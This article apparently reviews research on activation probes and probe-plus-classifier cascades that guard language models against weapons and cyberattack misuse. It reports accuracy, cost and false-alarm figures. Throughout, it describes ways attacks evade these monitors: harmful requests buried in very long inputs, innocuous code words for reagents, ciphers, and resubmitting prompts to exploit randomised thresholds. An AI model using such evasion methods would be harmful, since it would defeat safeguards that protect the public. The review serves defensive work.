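The compute figures for the probes and the retrained layer are partly illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture secret. The researchers liken the moving-average probe to a classifier 2% of the model's size. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one brought no clear further gain.

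The retrained layer beat much smaller classifiers on unfamiliar attacks, even though its loss was as high as theirs on data similar to its training set. The researchers suggest that it generalises better because it builds on the larger model's representations. The comparison may be unfair to the small classifiers, because the researchers could have trained them on far more data. Another limitation is that the red-teaming prompts came from attacks on a different system.

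The mean and moving-average probes are trained the same way, so the gap between them shows how much it matters how the scores are combined. In a long prompt, the dangerous part may be only a few sentences, and averaging over the whole prompt dilutes their scores. The moving-average probe keeps the highest value its average reaches, so a short dangerous passage can still trigger it.

McKenzie and colleagues got nearly the opposite result for high-stakes conversations. This category is much broader than weapons questions and includes requests for medical or financial advice. They trained probes on layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, using about 8,000 synthetic examples, and compared six ways of turning a whole text into one score. The best three used every token: a plain mean, a mean weighted by softmax towards high-scoring tokens, and an "attention" probe, which learns a second set of weights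 for how much each token counts. Taking the highest token score, or the highest average over a 40-token window, did relatively well on only one of the test sets, and using the last token alone did badly on all of them.

The attention probe averaged an AUROC of 0.916 across six test sets, so it scored a random high-stakes text above a random low-stakes one about 92% of the time. The same approach reached 0.913 on Gemma-3-27B and 0.887 on Llama-3.1-8B, so it did not need a very large model.

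The disagreement about averaging probably arises because the two tasks differ. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole situation, while a weapons request can be confined to one passage of an otherwise ordinary prompt. Length also matters, because shorter texts contain less harmless material to dilute the signal. He and colleagues, who used both kinds of data, report averages of about 300 tokens for the high-stakes examples and about 3,000 for the weapons-related exchanges.

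McKenzie and colleagues' softmax probe resembles the Anthropic method of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, but it uses the softmax to combine all the token logits into one score for the finished text. The Anthropic method uses the softmax only in training, to weight each position's error, and its probe still scores each token separately.

McKenzie and colleagues also found that adding as few as 32 labelled examples from a new setting improved a probe's performance there. With more such examples, the probe outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, their strongest language-model monitor. A developer could use the same approach to correct false alarms on biologists' conversations, if it had enough labelled examples of them.

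### False alarms from single words

Several of these probes react too strongly to particular words. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe gave a high-stakes label to a question about someone who had left through an emergency exit to collect a food delivery. When they removed the word "emergency", the label changed. This happened even though they had already filtered out training examples that a simple word count could classify.

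A team including He, Cunningham and Wei found the same weakness in the streaming method. They retrained the probe on three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. In one example, the probe flagged a request from a novelist who wanted names for fictional diseases and suggested "Neo-Ebola". The team blames the softmax weighting, which lets a few high-scoring positions determine what the probe learns.

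Their alternative averages the eight highest window averages in an exchange and applies ordinary cross-entropy to the result. They also penalize sharp variation in the logits, but only in harmless exchanges, because real evidence of harm can come in separate bursts and smoothing those away made detection worse.

He and colleagues measured detection at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, with extra emphasis on the lowest rates. On two biology test sets, the average scores out of 100 were:

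| Training method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted loss | 65.35 | 60.87 | 70.53 |
| Eight highest windows | 78.83 | 77.72 | 82.87 |
| Eight highest windows and penalty | 82.15 | 80.47 | 84.62 |

This improvement barely shows in ordinary AUROC, which rose only from 97.40% to 98.21% on Llama-3.1-8B, because AUROC weights all false positive rates equally, including those no service would accept.

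The gain also depended on the harmless examples in the test set. In one of the two sets, these were ordinary WildChat conversations, and the full method raised Gemma-2-9B's score only from 94.18 to 95.24. Most of Gemma's improvement therefore came from the other set, which contains only biology conversations, some harmful and some not. This fits the original probe's results, since it did well on WildChat but flagged too many scientists. On chemistry, the gains were only 2 to 3 points, and Llama-3.1-8B's results varied by about that much between training runs.

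He and colleagues argue that their method works because several windows must score high before the probe predicts harm. This explanation is incomplete because the windows overlap. One extreme token raises the average of all 16 windows that contain it, so the eight highest-scoring windows can all score high because of the same token. The improvement is well measured on these models, but it is unclear how much of it comes from requiring several high-scoring windows and how much from averaging before computing the loss.

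Scores also depended on which activations the probe read. Each layer of a language model adds two outputs to a running total, one from an attention step that draws on earlier tokens and one from a small network that processes each token separately. Most probes read the running total. On chemistry, probes that read the small networks' outputs scored 6.6 to 12 points higher, more than He and colleagues gained there from changing the loss.

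Even the improved probe makes mistakes of this kind. It flagged players' requests for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. He et al. also wrote 448 plainly innocent prompts, such as crossword clues and requests to correct a typo, around 64 alarming biological terms. Every probe and a language model fine-tuned as a classifier did worse on these prompts than on the main biology tests.

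## Why do probes miss attacks hidden in long inputs, and what fixes it?

A probe that works on short prompts can miss almost every attack hidden in a very long one. Many probes average their scores across tokens, so in a long input the scores from harmless text outweigh those from a short harmful passage. Taking the highest score instead catches the passage, but a long harmless input is also likely to produce a high score somewhere. Kramár and colleagues measured both failures in the January 2026 study that informed Google DeepMind's Gemini probes.

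### Testing on inputs of a million tokens

The researchers trained probes on activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise user prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The 3,175 training examples included no long inputs and only 41 attacks spread over several turns. The short attack prompts had fewer than 10,000 tokens.

To make long test inputs, Kramár and colleagues surrounded ordinary coding requests with public GitHub code that Gemini had recalled. These inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit. For the long attacks, they put a harmful request at the start of the code, at the end, or just before the last repository. An attacker could do the same by pasting in a large codebase containing one dangerous request.

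### How averaging dilutes a harmful passage

The simplest probe in the study averages the logits of all n tokens:

mean score = (1/n) × sum over j of w·x(j)

Suppose ten harmful tokens each have a logit of 10, every other token has a logit of −2, and the probe flags a prompt when its average logit is above 0. In a 40-token prompt, the average is (10 × 10 − 30 × 2)/40 = 1, so the probe flags it. In a 100,000-token prompt with the same ten harmful tokens, the average is (10 × 10 − 99,990 × 2)/100,000 = −1.9988, which is 0.0012 above the −2 that a harmless prompt would score. Each harmful token would need a logit of about 20,000 to bring the average up to zero.

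The mean linear probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones.

An attention probe tries to avoid this by learning which tokens matter. In this study, a small network first turns each activation x(j) into a shorter list y(j). The probe then has several "heads", each with two lists of learned weights. One list, q, determines how much a token counts, and the other, v, determines how harmful it looks:

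attention score = sum over heads of [sum over j of exp(q·y(j)) × v·y(j)] / [sum over j of exp(q·y(j))]

If a single head's q·y is 5 higher for the same ten harmful tokens than for the rest, each harmful token gets e^5, or about 148, times the weight of a harmless one. In the 40-token prompt, the ten tokens have 98% of the total weight and the score is about 9.8. In a 100,000-token input, they have only 1.5% and the score falls to −1.8. For the ten tokens to have half the weight, the difference in q·y would have to be 9.2 at that length and 11.5 in a million-token input. Training on short prompts does little to produce such a large difference, because a smaller one already separates those examples.

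The attention probe missed 87.88% of long attacks and flagged none of the harmless long inputs. Kramár and colleagues write that this design flags too many long inputs, but their results show the opposite.

Running an attention probe on a long input is cheap, even though its weights depend on every token. The system can update the score A of each head as a new token arrives:

A(new) = A(old) + β × (v·y − A(old))

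Here β is the new token's weight, exp(q·y), divided by the total weight of all tokens so far. The system only has to store A and that total for each head. The dilution occurs because β shrinks as the total grows, so a harmful token near the end of a long input barely changes the score.

### Designs that keep the highest score

The moving-average probe from Anthropic's 2025 work on prompts keeps the highest smoothed logit in the input. In the example above, with a smoothing factor of 0.5, the smoothed value climbs from −2 to 9.99 over the ten harmful tokens, whether the input has 40 tokens or 100,000.

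MultiMax, one of the designs introduced by Kramár and colleagues, drops the smoothing. Each head picks out the single token that looks most harmful to it, and the probe adds up the results:

MultiMax score = sum over heads of the highest v·y(j) in the input

These probes don't dilute a harmful passage, but they tend to raise more false alarms as inputs get longer. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. A harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would then trigger a false alarm about 0.1% of the time, and one of a million tokens about 63% of the time. Real tokens aren't independent, so the true figures would differ, but a threshold chosen on short prompts will still tend to be too low for long ones. The researchers chose their thresholds without using any long inputs.

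A MultiMax probe with 20 heads caught every long attack but also flagged 82.14% of harmless long inputs. With the default number of heads, it flagged 7.76% of them. More heads may increase these false alarms because the probe adds up more maxima, each of which tends to rise with input length.

The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. For one head and a window ending at token t:

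window score(t) = [sum over the last ten tokens of exp(q·y(j)) × v·y(j)] / [sum over the last ten tokens of exp(q·y(j))]

rolling score = highest window score(t) in the input

Harmless text outside the window can't dilute the score. An isolated odd token usually shares its window with nine ordinary ones, which helps limit its effect, but the attention weights can still give it most of the influence. Each activation also reflects the text before it, so the window captures context from beyond its own tokens.

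### Results on long inputs

The table gives the long-input results and a weighted error across all the study's tests, long and short. "MultiMax scoring" means the researchers trained the probe with rolling windows but took single-token maxima when running it.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
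| Linear probe, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 38.14% |
| Rolling attention probe (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Rolling attention probe, MultiMax scoring | 1.73% | 1.85% | 2.50% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 55.41% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
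| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.42% | 0.2% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The last three rows show language models that read the whole input and are prompted to detect cyber misuse. Long inputs were hard for them too, especially for Flash Lite, the smallest.

The selected probe missed half as many long attacks as Flash, but both missed so few that the difference could easily be partly chance. Kramár and colleagues had to discard 1,711 of their 2,147 long attacks because the underlying requests matched training examples. The published percentages fit a test of 231 attacks, of which the selected probe missed 7 and Flash missed 14.

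Flash missed fewer of the attacks that develop over several turns, 13.51% compared with 26.25% for the selected probe. But it flagged 14.09% of short hard negatives, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, while the probe flagged 6.71%. The moving-average probe missed only 5.41% of the multi-turn attacks, but it flagged 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

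Poor training settings may have held back the linear probes. On a separate set of public classification tasks, the team's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with about 0.95 for the linear classifier from earlier work. Kramár and colleagues attribute this gap to settings tuned for much larger probes. Better settings might therefore improve both linear rows of the table, but they are unlikely to remove the dilution, which comes from the averaging itself.

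### How the error weights shape the ranking

To rank the detectors, the researchers combined nine error rates into one number. They gave a weight of 50 to false positives on ordinary requests unrelated to cybersecurity ("over-triggering"), 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false positives on hard negatives. They weighted over-triggering heavily because attacks are rare in real traffic, and gave hard negatives a low weight because they considered occasional flags on them acceptable.

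Their formula attaches a weight to each of the nine test sets, but the published totals match only if the weights apply to the average of each category:

weighted error = (50 × over-triggering + 5 × misses + 2 × hard-negative false positives) / 57

For Flash, the three averages are about 0.5%, 11.5% and 16.9%, which gives (25 + 57.5 + 33.8)/57, or 2.04%. The result is useful for comparing detectors, but it doesn't mean that Flash misclassifies 2% of inputs.

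Long inputs make up one of the two over-triggering sets and one of the five attack sets. Flagging every harmless long input would therefore add 43.9 percentage points to a probe's weighted error, while missing every long attack would add only 1.75. This is why the attention probe, which missed 87.88% of long attacks, ranks well ahead of the moving-average probe, which missed 1.73%, and even ahead of Flash Lite. A developer who considered one successful attack worse than interrupting thousands of programmers would want a different ranking.

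Kramár and colleagues originally gave misses a weight of 1, but raised it to 5 because the lower weight produced very high miss rates. Under the original weights, they report a lower error for the selected probe (0.88%) than for Pro (0.94%) or Flash (1.32%). However, the probe's threshold was higher under those weights, so it missed 9.96% of long attacks instead of 3.03%.

In Kramár and colleagues' main results, the rolling probe with MultiMax scoring had an error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Pro. It beat only Flash Lite, which contradicts the paper's statement that it "outperforms all LLMs". Under the original weights, its error was 0.95%, still slightly higher than Pro's. The results better support the paper's more modest claim that its best probes perform comparably to Flash and Pro at a fraction of the cost. The cost difference is more than 10,000-fold, and a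 probe that passed uncertain cases to Flash had a lower estimated error than either the probe or Flash alone.

### Random seeds and error bars

Training a probe starts from random weights set by a number called a seed, so different seeds produce different probes. The researchers trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the probe with the lowest error on a validation set, a collection of examples separate from the final test. That set contained only short prompts, so the researchers could not use it to tell which seeds would do well on long ones.

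The effect on the two best rolling probes was quite different:

| Probe | Median seed | Seed chosen on validation | Best seed on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Rolling attention, MultiMax scoring | 3.1% | 2.5% | 1.9% |

The MultiMax version has the lower error after seed selection, but its typical seed does worse than that of the plain rolling version. Kramár and colleagues preferred the plain rolling version because its results varied less. The last column shows that some seeds were considerably better than the ones they picked. A developer couldn't identify those seeds without something like the test data, so adding long inputs to the validation set might be an easy way to improve the probes.

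For the moving-average probe, choosing a seed on validation data raised the test error from 8.4% to 8.6%. Probe design mattered much more than the seed, with median errors of 6.4% for the mean linear probe and 2.7% for the rolling attention probe.

The researchers resampled their results to estimate how often one design would beat another if they repeated the selection. The selected probe beat both linear probes every time and the ordinary attention probe more than 99.6% of the time. It won 51% of the time against the best design from their automated search and 48% of the time against the rolling probe with MultiMax scoring. These results are strong evidence that the rolling designs improve on the older ones, but hardly any evidence that one of the leading designs is better than another.

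Comparisons with the language models are even less certain. The probes' error bars are wide, and they measure only how much the result would change with another 100 seeds. The language models' error bars measure the uncertainty from having a limited number of test examples. Kramár and colleagues explain this difference, but that uncertainty affects every detector in the table, and the probes' error bars leave it out.

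### Training on long inputs

An attention probe can handle long inputs if its training data includes them. Training on long inputs cut its weighted error from 3.53% to 2.38%, the lowest of any probe in the study, and it missed 1.34% of long attacks. The 1.34% figure may not be exactly comparable with the others, because it doesn't correspond to a whole number of misses out of 231 attacks, and a different member of the team ran the experiment.

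Training on long inputs is expensive because, although the probe is small, it requires the activations of every token. Google does not publish Gemini's dimensions, but in the open model Gemma 3 27B, one layer's activations for a million-token input would fill about 11 GB. The full training set did not fit in the memory of the team's chips, so they had to keep moving data in and out. Even after they rewrote their software to load data faster, training cost 22 times as much as on short prompts.

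This burden applies only to training the probe, not to running it, so a developer might accept it for a single final version. It becomes a serious obstacle when a team wants to train 100 seeds of every design, retrain often as attacks change, or compare thousands of designs. The selected probe, trained without any long inputs, had a weighted error only 0.26 percentage points higher.

### An automated search for better designs

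The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and an automatic test scores each version. The best versions serve as examples for the next round. One run, which started from an ordinary attention probe, generated and tested about 2,500 designs.

The search independently produced probes that take maxima. An early successful version was a MultiMax probe that combined its heads using learned weights instead of a simple sum. The final version computes a set of features for every token and keeps each feature's highest and lowest values across the input. A last set of weights turns these values into a score. After retraining on the study's final data, this probe missed 4.76% of long attacks, flagged 1.72% of harmless long inputs and had a weighted error of 2.53%.

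Kramár and colleagues say this probe handles long inputs after training only on short ones. That is true of its weights, but the search used some long examples to score candidate designs. According to their main text, the score excludes harmless long inputs, but their appendix lists a weight for false positives on them as well as one for missed long attacks. Either way, the search could favour designs that handled long inputs well, so this probe provides weaker evidence of generalisation than the rolling probe, which the researchers designed by hand.

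The gains were also smaller than they first appeared. The researchers estimate that the search closed about half the gap between the original attention probe and the best possible performance. In the main results, the error fell from 3.53% to 2.53%, a 28% reduction. They think some of the early progress came from lucky seeds rather than better designs, a problem they reduced by running several seeds of each candidate. Late in the search, the programs began to include comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention", probably because one of the prompts had asked for crazy suggestions.

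### When the highest score is the wrong choice

Taking a maximum helps most when the evidence is short and the surrounding text is long. Kramár and colleagues found that the ordinary attention probe did as well as any design on the public classification tasks, where training and test texts were similar. Its median AUROC was 0.983, compared with 0.979 for the rolling version.

For short texts, taking the maximum over all tokens can be worse than reading only the last token. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested texts of up to 512 tokens in 20 domains and found an average AUROC of 0.952 for the last token, 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens. The last token's activation can draw on everything before it, which may be enough in a short text.

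Work on hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce, gives some support to the dilution explanation. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), taking the maximum beat averaging by 8.1 points of AUC (AUROC on a scale of 100) when Mistral-Nemo's answers were limited to 256 tokens, and by 12.1 points when the limit was 1,024. The lead also grew on a 70-billion-parameter model, from 2.8 to 4.6 points, but stayed at about one point on an 8-billion-parameter model. The 8-billion-parameter model's answers only doubled in length under the higher limit, while the other two models' answers became about four times as long.

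Learned attention weights don't reliably solve the problem either. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested attention probes on BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful and harmless answers. The probes performed almost as well as plain averaging on short answers but substantially worse on long ones. Balancing the number of examples in each class narrowed the gap but didn't close it. If harmful evidence is rare in the training data, the probe has few examples from which to learn which tokens contain it.

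Kramár and colleagues did not test probes that read every layer, as Anthropic's streaming probe does, or probes that judge an answer before it is finished. A guardrail that acts as soon as a smoothed score passes a threshold in effect uses the maximum of that score, so its risk of a false alarm also rises with the length of the answer. Developers therefore need to check its false positive rate on long answers separately.

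## Why are probes paired with a larger classifier?

A probe takes little compute but flags too many harmless requests, so developers combine it with a more precise external classifier in a cascade. The probe scores every exchange, and the system passes only the suspicious ones to the classifier.

### Why the first stage can afford false alarms

A guardrail that refuses whatever it flags needs a very low false positive rate, because every false alarm denies a user an answer. When a probe is the first stage of a cascade, the exchanges it flags go to a larger classifier, so a false alarm adds only some computation and perhaps a short delay. The developer can set the probe's threshold low enough to catch nearly all harmful exchanges and rely on the larger classifier to clear the harmless ones.

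At a threshold of 0.4, the probe caught all four harmful requests in the earlier invented example but also flagged two of the four harmless ones. If the probe alone decided what to refuse, the service would refuse half of all harmless requests, which users would not accept. In a cascade, the probe would instead escalate the six flagged requests to a second classifier, which would have to clear only the two harmless ones.

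Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the cost of such a system as

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where f is the share of harmless exchanges that the first stage escalates. They ignore harmful exchanges because they assume these are a negligible part of real traffic. In their 2025 experiments, the second stage was a classifier as large as the guarded model. Suppose that f is 5%. With the moving-average probe as the first stage, at an illustrative 0.1% of the guarded model's computation, the cascade costs 0.1% + 5%, or 5.1%. With the retrained final layer, which costs 4.25%, the total is 9.25%. Both first stages cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. For total costs under 5%, the probe was the better choice.

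The second stage only checks exchanges that the first stage flags, so a harmful exchange gets through if either stage misses it. If the probe misses 3% of harmful exchanges and the second stage misses 4% of those it receives, the cascade misses 6.9%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that this may allow new attacks, since an attacker only has to get a confidently harmless score from the weaker detector.

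False alarms, by contrast, become less common, because a harmless exchange is blocked only if both stages flag it. In some of the 2025 tests, the cascade did slightly better than the large classifier alone. The researchers think this happened because the two detectors tended to make different mistakes. At a low threshold, the first stage cleared many exchanges that the large classifier would have flagged wrongly and few that it would have flagged correctly. The researchers caution that this gain, measured on a fixed set of examples, may not hold against people who look for ways past the first stage.

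They also suggested two improvements. A system could include the first stage's score in the final verdict, as Anthropic's later system does. Or it could let the first stage settle clear cases in both directions and escalate only the uncertain ones, which Google DeepMind has tested.

### Anthropic's four systems

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared four successive guardrails against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. The table gives the computation each one uses, with the first set to 100, and the share of production traffic it refused or would have refused.

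| System | How it works | Relative computation | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier reads the answer together with the prompt | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | A small exchange classifier escalates to a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade system | A probe escalates to a combination of probe and external classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

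The exchange classifier judges the prompt and answer together, because judging them separately missed some attacks. Anthropic describes attackers who told the model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which made the answer look innocent to anyone who hadn't seen the prompt. Reading both together increased computation by 50% but roughly halved the refusal rate, presumably because the prompt often makes it clear that an alarming answer is harmless.

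The next system used less compute by running two external classifiers in a cascade. The larger was built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the smaller from an internal model about a third of its size. The final system replaced the smaller classifier with a probe.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of where the savings came from. The final system escalated about 5.5% of traffic to its second stage. If a typical escalated exchange costs as much to check as any other, running that stage on all traffic would cost about 64 on the table's scale (3.5/0.055). The fall from 150 to 64 would then come from newer classifiers and more efficient software, and the fall from 64 to 3.5 from running the second stage on only 5.5% of traffic. On the same assumptions, the smaller classifier in the two-stage cascade would account for about 21 of the cascade's 27.8 units, because it had to run on every exchange.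 Replacing it with a probe removes almost all of that cost.

The saving came with more refusals. The production-grade system flagged 50 of every 100,000 exchanges, compared with 36 for the cascade without a probe, which fits the probe's tendency to flag harmless scientific requests. However, the two systems handled different traffic, so part of the difference may be due to what people happened to ask. The paper describes the refusal rates as coming from the first week after each deployment, but it gives a whole month for the probe system.

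Anthropic's announcement instead reports an 87% drop, comparing the 0.05% with the 0.38% from its 2025 work, which Anthropic measured differently. When Anthropic reran the last-generation system, it got 0.073%, and the drop from that figure is about a third.

The company's estimate that the system adds about 1% to computation also depends on which model it guards. The estimate is for traffic on Claude Opus 4, a large model that takes a lot of computation to run. Checking an exchange with Haiku takes about the same amount of computation whichever model wrote the answer, so the overhead would be a larger percentage for a model that needs less, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

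The probe was probably a late addition to the production design. In another version of the paper's abstract, on the conference website, the "production-grade" system is the cascade without a probe, which has a 0.036% refusal rate, and probes are described as a technique the researchers explored.

### Following 100,000 exchanges through both stages

The figures for the final system come from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. At the rates Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report, 100,000 exchanges would divide as follows:

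- The probe scores all 100,000 and lets 94,500 continue without a further check.
- It escalates the other 5,500 to the second stage.
- The second stage clears about 5,450 of those and flags 50.

The probe therefore flags exchanges 110 times as often as the whole system does. Used alone at the same threshold, it would have refused more than one exchange in twenty.

How many of the 50 flags are correct depends on the base rate, the share of all exchanges that are harmful. Anthropic has not published one. Suppose that it is 1 in 100,000. Then there is only one harmful exchange to find, so at most 1 flag in 50 is correct and at least 49 are false alarms. If the system misses the harmful exchange, all 50 are false alarms. In general,

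share of flags that are correct = base rate × share of harmful exchanges caught / share of all exchanges flagged

The next table shows the highest possible share of correct flags at a flag rate of 0.05%, which occurs when the system catches every harmful exchange.

| Assumed base rate | Harmful exchanges in 100,000 | Highest possible share of correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.2% |
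| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 20% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 50 | 100% |

When harmful exchanges are rare, most of the alarms from even a very good detector can be false. In the example with one harmful exchange in 100,000, the false positive rate is only 0.049%, but if the system catches the harmful exchange, the other 49 of the 50 it flags are harmless. The cascade has still made the harmful exchange much easier to find, since it was 1 in 100,000 in the original traffic, 1 in 5,500 after the probe and 1 in 50 at the end, and a person could review those 50 exchanges in an afternoon.

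This arithmetic matters most when the developer decides what to do after a flag. Refusing 49 harmless requests to stop one serious attempt at a chemical weapon may be reasonable, particularly if most of the people affected can rephrase. Closing 50 accounts to stop one attacker would be much harder to defend. Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which is nearly right if harmful requests are very rare. If they are more common, the false positive rate could be well below 0.05%.

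The escalation rate also depends on what the first stage is meant to detect. OpenAI's topic classifiers can escalate an ordinary chemistry homework question, whereas Anthropic's probe is meant to detect harm and should let most homework pass.

### Combining the two scores

In Anthropic's system, the second stage does not simply overrule the first. For each escalated exchange, it computes

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

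Take three invented exchanges and a final threshold of 1:

| Exchange | Probe logit | Classifier logit | Final logit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist's question about a fictional plague | 3 | −5 | −0.60 | Cleared |
| Weapons question in an unusual code | 4 | −1 | 1.75 | Flagged |
| Harmless question with a very high probe score | 8 | −4 | 2.60 | Flagged |

In the second row, the external classifier leans towards "harmless", but the probe's high score raises the combined score above the threshold. The third row shows the drawback, which is that a sufficiently extreme error by the probe outweighs a correct verdict from the classifier. OpenAI's separate check, by contrast, can clear an exchange however high the activation classifier scored it. Although the weights of 0.55 and 0.45 are nearly equal, a detector whose logits vary over a much wider range than the other's will decide more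 of the cases.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also tested pairs of detectors with combined scores, using the same recorded attacks and the same method of setting thresholds as in their test of the probe alone. The probe and the Haiku classifier together missed the fewest attacks, far fewer than either missed alone. Combining the two external classifiers helped only modestly, although it takes more compute.

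The researchers chose the weights for each pair by minimising attack success on the test set, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new attacks. The effect is probably small because they adjusted only one number per pair, every pair had the same advantage, and equal weights did almost as well when pairing the probe with Haiku.

They explain the result by the detectors' different errors. Suppose that each score is the true harmfulness of an exchange plus a random error, and that the errors of the two detectors are equally large on average. If the correlation between the errors is ρ, averaging the scores leaves this fraction of the error variance:

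remaining variance = (1 + ρ)/2

Averaging removes only 5% of the variance at a correlation of 0.9, but 35% at 0.3. With less random error in the scores, fewer harmless exchanges score high by accident, so the developer can lower the threshold and catch more attacks at the same false positive rate.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ranked the red-teaming exchanges by each detector's score and found that the probe's ranking was less similar to Haiku's than the smaller external classifier's was. If an attack relies on a cipher that the guarded model can decode but a smaller model cannot, the probe may have information that the external classifiers lack.

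This evidence supports the explanation but doesn't settle it. Two detectors can rank most attacks differently and still miss the same few, and the shared misses are what an attacker needs. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for a simpler arrangement in which either of two safeguards can block an input. If an attack gets past them with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is now the correlation between their misses, it gets past both with probability

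p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, the share that gets past both is 1% when their misses are uncorrelated, 3.7% when the correlation is 0.3 and 8.2% when it is 0.8. People often argue for layers of defence by multiplying the two miss rates, which can therefore greatly overstate the protection.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested whether safeguards that look different fail on different requests. They applied seven to Vicuna-7B, a small open model, including two probes, an 8-billion-parameter guard classifier and a filter for improbable text. They attacked each safeguard separately with the same 100 harmful requests and recorded which ones got a harmful answer. Even without a safeguard, the results of two runs of the same attack had a correlation of 0.62, largely because some requests get a harmful answer more easily than others. The researchers could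 not distinguish the correlation for any of the 21 pairs of safeguards from that level.

Their experiment differs from Anthropic's in important ways. The attacks adapted to each safeguard, so the experiment compares the requests that got through rather than identical prompts. The models were also small, and the measurements were imprecise. The results are still a good reason not to assume that a probe and a text classifier fail independently just because they work differently. One of the probes distinguished ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.93, but it blocked none of the prompts optimised to get past it. A cascade would use a lower threshold and might escalate some of those prompts, but the rest would never reach the second stage.

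Another drawback of letting every layer block independently is that false alarms accumulate. All seven safeguards together refused 83% of the harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% expected from separate measurements. A cascade avoids this by requiring a second check before it refuses.

### Google DeepMind's two thresholds

Google DeepMind's study of cyberattack prompts tested a cascade with two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's logit is below the lower threshold and as harmful if the logit is above the upper one. If the logit falls between them, a Gemini model classifies the prompt instead.

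To choose the thresholds, the researchers sort example prompts by the probe's logit and start by sending all of them to Gemini. They then return prompts to the probe from the two ends of the list, at each step choosing the end that adds the least error per Gemini call saved. Sometimes this lowers the error, because the probe is right about a prompt that Gemini gets wrong, so the cascade can be more accurate than either the probe or Gemini alone.

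The best combination sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and cost roughly one fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. Both figures can be right only if the prompts sent to Flash were much cheaper than average, which is possible because the test included prompts of nearly a million tokens. The paper's appendix elsewhere gives the share as about 3%, which would fit the cost better.

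The combination had a lower estimated error than the probe or Flash alone, but the error bars overlap. The researchers also chose the best operating point from a curve plotted on test data, much as the Anthropic team tuned its weights, but they consider this harmless because they varied only one parameter. The large cost saving is well supported, while the gain in accuracy could be due to chance. Sending more prompts to the language model beyond the best operating point increased the error, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the cheaper Flash as the second stage at every level of spending.

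To meet an exact budget, a developer might have to switch randomly between two pairs of thresholds. This could help attackers, who can resubmit the same prompt until they get the pair that favours them.

The upper threshold is the main difference from Anthropic's design, which sends even the highest-scoring exchanges to a second check. On real traffic, skipping that check would save little computation, and a false alarm is most likely to deny someone an answer in these high-scoring exchanges. In the example of 100,000 exchanges, the system escalated 5,500 and flagged 50 of them. If the probe had decided those 50 on its own, the second stage's workload would have fallen by less than 1%. An upper threshold saves more on a test set in which attacks are common.

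### Choosing which cases to escalate

Both designs use the probe's score to decide when to run a second check. Hua, Baskerville and colleagues (2025) study the more general problem of combining several monitors under a cost limit in *Combining Cost-Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety*. A second check is worth running only if it improves the verdict, and the probe's uncertainty is an imperfect guide to whether it will.

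*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples where an existing method made the wrong choice about escalating a conversation to a larger model. The method, from McKenzie and colleagues, escalates the conversations in a batch whose probe scores are closest to the batch's median. In the first example, a probe trained to detect high-stakes conversations correctly gave a routine report on a wrist scan a low score, 0.051. The method escalated the report, and the larger model wrongly labelled it high-stakes. In the second, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The probe was confidently wrong, so the method did not escalate the conversation, although the larger model would have corrected the error.

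Pona and colleagues instead define the value of a second check as

value = probability the larger model gives the correct label − probability the probe gives it

The value is −0.95 for the wrist scan and +1.00 for the car. Since nobody knows the correct label in live use, the system uses a second probe trained to predict the value from the activations. The system escalates a conversation when the prediction is above a threshold, and it can do this as each conversation arrives, without waiting for a batch.

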